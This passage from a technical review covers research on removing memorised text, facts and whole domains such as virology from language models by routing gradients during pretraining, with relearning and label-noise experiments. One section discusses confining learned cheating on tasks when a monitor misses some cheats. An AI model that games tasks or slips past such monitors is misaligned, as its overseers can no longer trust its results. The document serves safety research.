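A memorised paragraph is harder to locate in a network than a single fact. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorised paragraph depends on many triggers throughout the model, which are entangled with the model's general language abilities. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the difficulty of preventing memorisation to the same entanglement.

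Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They used two existing methods to find and delete the neurons associated with the repeated stories. This made the model worse at predicting new stories. The damage was smaller when the repeated material contained random strings of tokens, which have less in common with ordinary text.

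Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, had more success with removal after training. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to the Pythia models memorising certain passages, then set the highest-ranked parameters to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing a tiny fraction of the parameters stopped it from reproducing the passages, while its loss on other text changed by less than 0.1.

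Their test for removal is easier to pass, though. It counts a passage as memorised only if the model, given 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32, so removal counts as successful if the model gets one token wrong. Such a model can still predict the passage far better than a model that never saw it.

### A strict gradient mask

Before designing the sinks, Ghosal and colleagues tried a strict form of gradient routing. Repeated stories updated only the memorisation neurons, and all other stories updated only the general neurons. Even with every neuron in place, this model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, probably because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

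The mask prevented repeated stories from updating the general neurons. Deletion still caused damage because the memorisation neurons stayed active on ordinary stories and slightly changed every prediction. For example, if they add 0.3 to a score that should be 1, the general neurons learn to contribute only 0.7, which is all that remains after deletion. Ghosal and colleagues proved that a simplified linear network adapts in this way. They measured the damage immediately after deletion, without the brief repair that Cloud and colleagues used.

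### How sinks collect memorised text

Memorisation sinks work by switching neurons off in the forward pass. In the small experiments, 70% of the hidden neurons in each MLP were shared and ran on every story. The other 30%, about 1,230 neurons per layer, were sinks. Each story's identity number seeded a random number generator that picked about 30% of the sinks, so the same story always ran with the same 370 or so sinks, and each sink was on for about 30% of stories. All active neurons learned normally, and the method did not need labels for the repeated stories.

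Nothing in this design forbids the shared neurons from memorising a story. Whether they do depends on what happens between two appearances of it. In the paper's simplified theory, training on a story raises the score of its correct next token, and training on other stories lowers that score again. If the story appears k times in N training steps, the two groups of neurons contribute roughly

shared neurons: k × rise − (N − k) × drop

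sinks: k × rise − p × (N − k) × drop

where p is the share of other stories for which a sink is on. Suppose each appearance adds 1 and each other story subtracts 0.01. After 100 appearances and 10,000 other stories, the shared neurons have gained 100 − 100 = 0. With p = 0.3, the sinks have gained 100 − 30 = 70.

General patterns such as grammar behave differently because other stories reinforce them. The shared neurons run on every story, which helps them learn these patterns. As in absorption, a story's sinks also leave less error for the shared neurons to correct.

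To check the theory, Ghosal and colleagues showed a model the same story every 40 steps. In ordinary training, the loss on that story kept falling and rising sharply, even late in training. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

Eichin and colleagues found independent evidence of this interference by simulating updates at saved points in the training of the Pythia models. Updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation of passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, which may be why such passages need so much repetition. But these updates hardly disturbed memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, and interference was weaker in larger models. Shared neurons might therefore retain some rare passages even when sinks are available. Experiments with stories repeated 128 times do not test this possibility.

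### What remained after deletion

An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. In a model trained with sinks, deleting the sinks raised the loss to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorised the stories, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorised text. The loss after deletion was rising late in training, which suggests that further training was gradually erasing that text from the shared neurons.

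With its sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. It did so even though training never switched off all the sinks at once. Ghosal and colleagues argue that each sink is on too rarely for the shared neurons to come to depend on it. Smaller models lost more general performance.

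The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on web text, with a small set of repeated children's stories. In ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories fell to about a two-hundredth of the loss on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap while keeping the benefit of repetition for predicting new stories. This reduction is useful, but much memorisation could remain, and they left resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

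The method depends on keeping each sink off most of the time. Turning on 30% of the sinks for each story worked best, and isolation broke down at 70%. In the example above, raising p to 0.7 would cut the sinks' gain from 70 to 30, because other stories would interfere with them almost as often as with the shared neurons.

A story's identity also has to be fairly consistent across its appearances. Ghosal and colleagues randomly changed the identity in some appearances of each repeated story. The method tolerated changes in up to 10% of appearances, but at 50% it no longer isolated the stories effectively. A likely reason is that a wrong identity switches off most of the sinks that have learned the story. The error is then large again, and the shared neurons, which are always on, learn from it.

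For the larger models, the identity was a hash, a number calculated from the document's tokens. Exact copies get the same hash, but changing one word would normally change it, so lightly edited copies of a text would train different sinks.

### Tying facts to their sources

Memorisation sinks remove all the memorised text together. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a version called NULLs to remove one source at a time, where a source can be an article, a publisher or a group of related documents. Each source's identity selects a much sparser set of sinks, and switching off that set is meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen the source.

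The main experiment used a model with one billion parameters, trained on about six million Wikipedia articles, each with its own identity. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Each sink was on for 1.25% of articles, so two articles shared only 1.25 sinks on average. Because sets can overlap, 8,000 sinks are enough to give millions of articles different combinations.

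The researchers tested recall with fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

after adjusting for the length of the answers. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact. They compared the model with one that they had retrained without the target articles. When they switched off an article's sinks, they switched on those of the most similar other article.

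| Kind of fact | Retrained model | NULLs with the article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|
| In one article only, and not predictable from others | Does not know it | Mostly loses it |
| In one article only, but predictable from others | Knows it | Keeps it |
| In several articles | Knows it | Keeps it |

Two methods that train a finished model to forget an article did much worse, because they damaged facts from similar articles about as quickly as facts from the target.

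The number of sinks per article mainly affected how much the model learned. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, raising it from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 when the article's own sinks were on, but had no consistent effect when they were off. Shrinking the pool of sinks, which made articles share more of them, weakened recall and caused slight leakage into the shared neurons. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of equal size averaged 55.5%.

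In a second experiment, the researchers divided a collection of web text into 5,000 topic clusters, added the seven Harry Potter books as another source, and trained a model on all of it. With the books' sinks off, the model matched one trained without the books, both on passages from them and on questions about them. Searching for adversarial prompts extracted no more text from it than from the model trained without the books. The researchers also tested relearning by fine-tuning both models on some passages, and both learned to predict other passages at about the same rate. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps.

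These tests switched sinks off but left their weights in the model, so anyone who has the weights and can work out a source's mask could switch its sinks back on. Setting the weights to zero would prevent this, but it would also damage other sources that use the same sinks. Deleting one random article's sinks from the Wikipedia model would remove 1.25% of the pool, and about 55 such deletions would remove half of it. NULLs therefore seem better suited to a model that its developer hosts than to one that others can download.

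The developer also has to choose the sources before training. If each article has its own identity, the developer cannot easily remove a topic that spans thousands of articles. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, used similar shielding to help small models store rare facts. They sorted web documents into nested topic clusters and gave each cluster its own block of parameters, which the model loads only for related text. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of this memory reduced one model's accuracy in recalling elements' atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. This preliminary test shows that the model relied heavily on those blocks, but it did not measure how quickly the shared parameters could relearn the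 facts.

### Open and restricted shared weights

In NULLs, every article fully updates the shared neurons, and only the training dynamics keep unique facts out of them. GRAM's auxiliary spread limits how often restricted batches update the core, which Roland and colleagues call a potentially important difference. They varied the spread in a model trained on children's stories with four removable topics. The table shows how well the model predicted the removed topics, measured as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss.

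| Training | After removal | After fine-tuning on the removed topics |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core closed to restricted batches (spread 0) | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, core open to all restricted batches (spread 1) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Removed topics filtered out | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With the core fully open, the model could relearn the topics almost completely, but opening it improved predictions on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97 on the same scale.

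Open shared weights thus leaked much more in GRAM than in NULLs. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but overlap between texts is a plausible one. The rest of Wikipedia does little to reinforce a fact from a single article. A topic such as deadlines appears in thousands of stories, so what the core learns from one story helps with others. The Harry Potter books are a larger source than an article, but they made up a tiny share of the training data, and many of their names and details rarely appear elsewhere.

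### Why cheating is harder to confine

On this account, cheating should be much harder to confine than a text or a fact, because a program can read an article's identity from its title or calculate it from its tokens, whereas a monitor has to judge whether an attempt is a cheat. The noise experiment shows that errors in identity can cause leakage. However, its 10% and 50% noise levels are a poor guide to how many cheats a monitor can safely miss, because a wrong identity switches off most of the right sinks, while GRAFT keeps its removable adapter on when the monitor misses a cheat.

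Overlap between tasks is probably the bigger obstacle. A unique fact fades from the shared neurons because training on other articles erodes it. A way of cheating that works on one task may work on many others, so further training can reinforce it in the shared neurons, as it does grammar. In the Wikipedia experiment, facts that appeared in several articles survived when the researchers switched off one article's sinks. Cheating that works across tasks can be expected to survive in the same way, which would count as leakage even though it was the desired result for shared facts.

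A developer could give all flagged cheats one identity, which is roughly what routing to a single module does. But shielding works best if the module is off for everything except cheating, while absorption requires it to be on for all unflagged attempts, including honest ones. In GRAFT, training on those honest attempts may overwrite part of what the removable adapter has learned, unless its neurons come to respond only to cheating.

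## Experiments that confine knowledge and capabilities during pretraining

A field such as biology should be harder to confine than a single fact, because many documents teach it and much of it also appears in neighbouring fields. The capabilities that worry developers most, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, depend on whole fields. In the most detailed tests, Shilov and colleagues ran an experiment using Selective Gradient Masking to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and Roland and colleagues ran a series of experiments using GRAM on several restricted domains. Both teams compared routing with filtering out the labelled documents, because a model that never trained on them is a natural benchmark for removal.

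### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They assigned each article to whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's classifier scored highest. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The removable module held about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

They compared this model with models trained on data filtered in two ways. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain some biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with filtered data trained more on the remaining articles. The results are averages over three runs.

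Ablation can push the probability of biological terms almost to zero, which produces a very high loss even if the model still has much of the knowledge. The researchers therefore applied a small correction to every model, including the filtered ones, before measuring anything. The correction adds one trained number per token, which makes that token more or less likely in every context.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because a small improvement late in training takes far more computation than the same improvement early on. Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a *compute penalty*. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve for each group of topics:

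loss = α × C^(−β)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and α and β are fitted constants. A penalty of 99% on biology means an ordinary model could reach the same biology loss with 1% of the computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. The table gives the penalties in per cent.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
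| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Routing removed the most biology, but the filters came close. The 99% figure is also a slight extrapolation, because even the smallest model used to fit the curve took about 1.8% of the largest one's computation. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical in this setting. They argue for routing because larger models learn more from each example, and so might learn a lot from the few that a filter misses.

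The methods differ more on related fields. The strict filter removed all the medicine and chemistry articles, which made the model worse at those fields. The routed and weakly filtered models both trained on these articles, but the routed model learned less biology. Absorption would explain this, since the biology module could take up some of the biology in a medical article. But the routed model was also much worse at the related fields than the weakly filtered one, so the removal wasn't precise. The case for routing is that, for any given loss on related fields or on general topics, the routed model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model.

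Shilov and colleagues give the compute penalty on general topics as 5% with their measurements, but as 6% in their introduction and a closing remark. The 5% figure is the better one to use, though the difference matters little. If loss fell with the tenth root of compute, for example, a 5% penalty would raise loss by only about 0.5%. The gap to the filtered models is larger, at 15–20 percentage points, because those models improved on general topics by training on more general-topic data.

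Two further checks support the main result. Losses rose across a broad range of tokens in the biology articles, so the high average loss did not come from just a few biological terms that the model had become extremely bad at predicting. Repeating the experiment with military topics as the target produced the same pattern.

The original form of gradient routing did much worse on the same task. At the end of training, its losses on biology and on everything else were about the same as those of a weakly filtered model 20% of the way through training. It had learned everything slowly, including biology, and at equal general performance it removed no more biology knowledge than the weak filter did.

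### Relearning biology

In their relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained all of each model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until the model's biology loss matched the ordinary model's. For comparison, they also tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal signals on the target subject.

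| Method | Steps to regain biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the routed model needed two thirds of that amount in further training to catch up. If the knowledge had survived intact in the kept parameters, it should have returned much sooner, as it did after RMU.

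The routed model's slow relearning might also be explained by its slightly worse performance on general topics, since a worse model might learn everything more slowly. To test this, the researchers repeated the relearning test on earlier copies of the filtered models whose general loss was close to the routed model's. These copies came from steps 8,500 (weak filtering) and 8,000 (strict filtering) of about 9,700. The routed model took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered one, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. General degradation therefore can't account for the result.

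However, the routed model's biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two followed the same course only later. Shilov and colleagues suspect that some of the knowledge was erased only superficially. If so, a little training may undo part of routing's lead over filtering, which was 99% against 95% straight after ablation.

### How much the full model knew

Even with the module switched on, the strictly masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. An ordinary model would need 15% of the training computation to match it in that state and 1% to match it after ablation. On this scale, strict masking achieved most of its effect as filtering does, by preventing the model from learning biology, and ablation removed only the rest.

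This doesn't matter if a developer wants only the restricted model, but it defeats the purpose if they also want to offer a knowledgeable version to trusted users. A likely cause is the module's small size, since less than 2% of the parameters had to learn nearly everything from the labelled articles.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser versions. One also let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP down-projections, and enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per layer. The full model's penalty on biology fell from 85% to 30%, with almost no harm to performance elsewhere. But after ablation the penalty was only 88%, compared with 99% for strict masking and 95% for the weak filter. An ordinary model could match this ablated model with 12% of the computation and the filtered one with 5%, so leaving more weights open made removal less effective than filtering. Because the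 module's size changed along with the mask, the experiment doesn't separate their effects on the full model. The extra biology knowledge left after ablation is easier to explain, because it must be in parameters that the developer kept.

### The compute ratio

GRAM is meant to produce both kinds of model from one training run, so Roland and colleagues needed to measure retained and removed capabilities on one scale. Their *compute ratio* is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach a given loss:

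compute ratio = steps at which the ordinary model reaches this loss / steps at which it reaches its own final loss

To calculate it, they measured the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fitted the curve

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−a)

where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and a are constants fitted separately for each domain. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss L:

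s = (A/L)^(1/a) − s₀

Suppose a is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 3.00. A model with a loss of 3.215, about 7% higher, then has a compute ratio of (3.00/3.215)¹⁰, or about 0.50. The ratio exceeds 1 if a model has a lower loss than the ordinary one.

The target ratio is 1 or more for a retained capability. For a removed capability, it would ideally be 0, but general text teaches a model something about almost any subject, so a filtered model's ratio is a more realistic target. A ratio of 0.01 resembles Shilov and colleagues' penalty of 99%, but the two shouldn't be compared directly because the training text differed and because the ratio comes from finished models of different sizes, while the penalty comes from a single model's progress during training.

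Roland and colleagues first used the ratio on children's stories, with a 26-million-parameter model and four removable topics. In the table, "After fine-tuning" refers to a short relearning test on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
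| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics. Fine-tuning restored the MaxEnt model's knowledge of those topics almost completely, while GRAM stayed as close to filtering after fine-tuning as before. The LoRA adapters scored lowest on removed topics, but their base model was also the worst of the four at general stories, so some of the apparent removal is due to a weaker model overall.

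The researchers also tried DEMix, an older design with a separate block for each kind of data and no shared core MLP. It scored only 0.18 on retained topics and 0.25 on general stories, because each small block had to learn basic language separately. This is a reason to use a shared core despite the risk of leakage.

Sample stories illustrate the ratios. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship landing in his yard. GRAM, with its module for alien encounters removed, wrote a coherent story about tiny robots working in the fields instead.

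GRAM also worked when Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text constant. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and performance on retained topics at about 0.9. Performance on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, and tended to rise as the number of topics grew and each module had less text to learn from.

### Four restricted domains in real text

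The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers served as a control. Without them, a model might have predicted virology papers badly only because it had never seen the layout of a scientific article.

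For the filtering benchmark, Roland and colleagues trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four with one restricted domain added. A single GRAM model came close to matching all five on general text, the retained domain and the removed domains, with a fifth of the training computation. With only its virology module on, it reached a ratio of about 0.98 on virology. The researchers could also turn a module up gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Capability in the module's domain rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text hardly changed.

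The match with filtering is surprising at first, because the core learned from about half of the restricted batches. Absorption may have limited what the core learned, since the relevant module was on for all of those batches. Routing can also weaken the core. In the story experiments, a core that was completely closed to restricted batches was worse at the removed topics than a filtered model. A routed model that matches a filtered one may therefore have learned something from the restricted text and lost a similar amount for other reasons.

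In their relearning test, Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of text at 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, per removed domain. They trained for up to 200 passes through that text and recorded the best result, whereas Shilov and colleagues had trained until the capability came back. GRAM, filtering and LoRA adapters all resisted relearning well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. However, the passages amounted to only 1.3% of the domain's training text. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect that more text or computation would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

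With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, though its method is simpler. The researchers trained the core on general text alone and froze it before adding the adapters, so restricted text could not leak into the core as long as the labels were right. They caution that small amounts of restricted text and short training suit LoRA, and that it might fall behind if the adapters had more to learn.

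The two methods differed when several modules were on together. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse in every category. GRAM's virology score was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although training on labelled text never used more than one module at a time. One GRAM run can therefore provide all 16 combinations of modules, which would take 16 runs with filtering. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. One possible explanation is that the core sometimes trained on general text with a random module switched on, so it learned to work with unneeded modules on.

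The difference probably doesn't come from the type of module. In a separate test with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and, conversely, trained small MLPs on a frozen core. The results depended on the training method and hardly on the type of module. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA adapters confined behaviour less well than small MLPs. The two findings are compatible if the type of module matters mainly when unflagged examples train both parts at once. In Roland and colleagues' test, every batch had a label that determined which modules were on.

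GRAM's clearest advantage over both LoRA and filtering appeared when half the labels were missing. The best evidence for absorption in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model also appeared with half the labels missing.

### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. The restricted domains stayed at 1% of the general text. At each size, they compared GRAM with LoRA adapters and a filtered model, using the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

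With all three methods, performance on general text and virology stayed close to the ordinary model's, while the compute ratio on the removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any domain mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can do without text from that domain. A large model has already learned most of the general language skills, so more of its further progress depends on specialised text that the restricted model doesn't get.

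This is encouraging, but removal improves with scale only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. The largest ordinary model used about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so a ratio of 0.1 at five billion parameters would still correspond to about 1,000 times the computation of the smallest run. For misuse, the absolute level of capability matters, and restriction slows its growth without stopping it.

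The relearning results also improved with model size, but they need a similar correction because the test used the same half a million tokens for every model. That was more than a fifth of the text the smallest model would have seen in each restricted domain, but about 0.2% for the largest. The attack therefore became relatively weaker as the models grew, which would make any method look more resistant. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement would remain if the attacker's data grew with the model.

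At five billion parameters, GRAM's result on virology, the retained domain, was well above the trend, apparently because the training procedure changed at that size. The smaller GRAM models used a cruder method of adding up gradients across small batches, which weakened what the modules learned, and the researchers compensated by repeating the restricted text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they kept each module's gradient total separate but left the extra repetition in place, so its modules learned more than intended.

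A test at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Without the extra repetition, switching from the old procedure to the new one raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed domains barely moved, from 0.70 to 0.69. The anomaly therefore gives little reason to doubt the removal trend, but the last point in the series comes from a different procedure. That point and the one at two billion parameters also come from a single run each, whereas the smaller sizes had three runs each. The evidence for the trend is therefore much firmer below two billion parameters.

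### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone do harm. Wikipedia's biology articles and published virology papers are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of hazardous biology. Biology was also a larger share of their training text than truly dangerous material is likely to be, which gave the module more to learn from. Loss on a whole field is a sensitive measure, but it averages over everything in the field, so a model might predict virology papers poorly and still contain the few facts an attacker needs.

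The evidence for filtering is more direct. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and tested models on questions about harmful capabilities. Accuracy fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while the models retained useful capabilities. No comparable result exists for Selective Gradient Masking or GRAM.

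The filters in the routing experiments may not be the strongest baselines either, because they kept or discarded whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* tests filters that remove individual tokens, with medical knowledge as the target. These outperformed document filters. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, they multiplied the compute needed to learn the target domain by 7,000 (a penalty of 99% corresponds to a factor of 100), while preserving knowledge of related fields. The targets and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but routing's advantage over document filters on Wikipedia might shrink or disappear against a more precise filter.

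Entanglement limits both filtering and routing. In the Wikipedia experiment, both made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. GRAM's effect looks more precise in a few example sentences that Roland and colleagues chose, where removing a module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "latency", "viral" and "fission" rather than on ordinary words. But a dangerous capability may depend less on rare vocabulary than on reasoning that a model also needs for harmless science.

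The effect of later training is also unknown. The models in these experiments only continue text. Before release, a developer would normally teach a model to follow instructions and then apply reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues say these steps could reinforce or erode the separation. If each combination of GRAM's modules needed its own later training, the developer would also lose part of the saving that makes a single pretraining run attractive.

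A user can also restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. In an online discussion of Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether removal would remain useful once models could work out missing knowledge or keep learning after release. The reply was that removal would still make misuse more expensive, and that the developer of a hosted model could watch for users who supply large amounts of virology. Such monitoring isn't possible once people can download the weights.

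No developer appears to have reported using gradient routing to remove a capability from a released model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the GRAM research to a general audience, states that the company has not applied the method to any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues write that building it into a production system would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. By contrast, leading developers increasingly use filtering, according to Shilov and colleagues.

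## Experiments with missing or wrong labels

Filtering is simpler than routing and, with accurate labels, removes a capability about as well. The case for routing therefore depends largely on how it performs when labels are missing or wrong, and on absorption in particular. Researchers have tested this by withholding labels and measuring how much of the capability remains after ablation.

### Absorption in three steps

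Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption in 2024 to explain why routing only some of the unwanted data also seemed to confine what the model learned from the rest. In their account, training on flagged examples builds features in the removable module. Those features also reduce the error on unflagged examples, so training pushes the kept parameters less strongly to develop the same features.

When a language model is trained to predict the next token, the gradient pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the next word in an unflagged story is "tree", and the kept parameters alone would give it a probability of 0.1. With the module off, the push would be 0.9. If the module raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

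Even with smaller updates, the kept parameters can slowly learn the same features over many unflagged examples, especially if they start learning at the same time as the module, as in the toy model of shares. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it, which would make the module better at absorbing later examples.

### Forest stories with some labels missing

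In the first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 children's stories, a fifth of which contained words such as "tree" or "forest". They labelled varying shares of these forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary. They then measured how much each removal method raised the loss on forest stories, both immediately and after retraining the model on 64 of them.

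When any labels were missing, routing raised the loss more than filtering did on both measures. DEMix, which has a separate block for each kind of data, failed whenever labels were incomplete. Its forest block never ran on unlabelled stories, so it could not reduce the error on them. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it cleanly, because DEMix also made the forest block learn everything about forest stories without the ordinary block's help.

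Deleting the added neurons had almost no effect in a control model that had the same neurons but no routing, so deletion alone does not explain the higher loss. The negative mask weights are a more serious concern. They push the original neurons away from predicting words such as "tree", which could raise the loss without any absorption. If this were the cause, the extra loss should fall on the routed tokens. In preliminary measurements, however, the routed model had a lower loss on the routed tokens than a model trained without forest stories, and a higher loss on the other tokens in those stories.

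However, a higher loss than filtering does not necessarily mean better removal. Cloud and colleagues published sample stories from models trained on 1.6 million stories. The filtered model continued an opening about a big oak tree with a fairly coherent story in which the oak was a character called Bob who went shopping for thread. The routed model, after ablation and repair, wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." It sometimes left out words even when the opening had nothing to do with forests. In one example, the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy".

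Some of the loss on forest stories therefore probably comes from damage to the model's general language ability rather than from missing knowledge of forests. Performance on ordinary stories also fell in proportion to the amount of data that Cloud and colleagues routed, so better labelling removed more knowledge of forests but also increased this damage.

### Labels that cover only a few words

Cloud and colleagues also tried labels that covered only a narrow part of a subject, whereas in the story experiment the labelled and unlabelled stories were alike. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and, wherever the next token was "California", let the gradient through only one dimension of the signal that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although they had restricted the gradient only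 for "California". Changing the value of this dimension steered the model towards writing about California and other states.

This is weak evidence for absorption. Language models tend to represent related words similarly, so moving one word into a dimension is likely to move related words there too. The experiment also steered the model rather than deleting the dimension and testing what the model had lost.

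The virology experiment routed only 20 tokens, so most words in a virology text never triggered routing. After ablating the model, the researchers repaired it with about four million tokens of ordinary web text, then retrained it on two virology documents and recorded the lowest loss it reached. The table gives the rise in loss compared with the model before ablation.

| Text | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
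|---|---|
| Virology, all tokens | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 0.171 |
| Ordinary educational web text | 0.032 |

The rise was nearly as large without the routed tokens, so the model had also become worse at predicting words outside the list of 20. Absorption would explain this, because a module that learns to predict "virus" and "genome" could also help predict the words around them.

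The repair could also explain the gap. Immediately after ablation, the loss had risen more on ordinary text than on virology. The repair then used four million tokens of ordinary text and only two virology documents, so performance on ordinary text had a much better chance to recover. Deleting 80 neurons per layer from a model trained without routing and then applying the same repair would show how much of the gap comes from this imbalance. Without such a control, the experiment shows that the effect extends beyond the labelled words, but not how much of it is due to routing.

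### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Selective Gradient Masking. They had a language model translate a large set of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, treating Spanish as the unwanted material. Because they knew the true language of every story, they could withhold an exact share of the Spanish labels.

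The removable module contained one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. With complete labels, the unwanted group contained all the Spanish stories, the harmless group contained a quarter of the English stories, and the other English stories were unlabelled. To simulate errors, the researchers moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, so training on those stories updated the whole network.

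Filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish stories escaped the filter, and the model's loss on Spanish fell sharply. The routed model's loss fell much more slowly and stayed above the filtered model's at every non-zero error rate tested. With 1% of the labels missing, or about seven million tokens, the routed model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never trained on it.

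In the same test, the routed model was also slightly worse at English. Its final English loss matched the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training. This general weakness does not fully explain the routed model's higher Spanish loss, because at any given English loss, its Spanish loss was still higher than the filtered model's.

The researchers also tested the opposite mistake, in which the classifier flags English stories as Spanish. With either method, the final model loses most of the benefit of training on those stories. Across most combinations of the two errors, routing did worse than filtering on English, and the gap was largest when the classifier was good. On Spanish, routing did clearly better at most settings where the classifier missed anything, particularly when it caught 40–80% of the Spanish stories.

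These comparisons slightly favour routing for two reasons. First, all models trained for one pass through their data, so a filter that wrongly discarded English stories also shortened training. Second, 10% of the English stories always carried a correct "harmless" label, whatever the classifier's error rate. A developer with a poor classifier would have to get that correctly labelled sample some other way.

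### Converting loss into leaked tokens

To measure how much the kept parameters had learned from unflagged Spanish, Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of it. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted each model's Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. They then found the point on this curve that matched the routed model's loss after ablation. Leakage is defined as

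leakage = Spanish tokens giving an ordinary model the same loss / unflagged Spanish tokens that the routed model saw

In their worked case, 20% of the Spanish text was unflagged, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the routed model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

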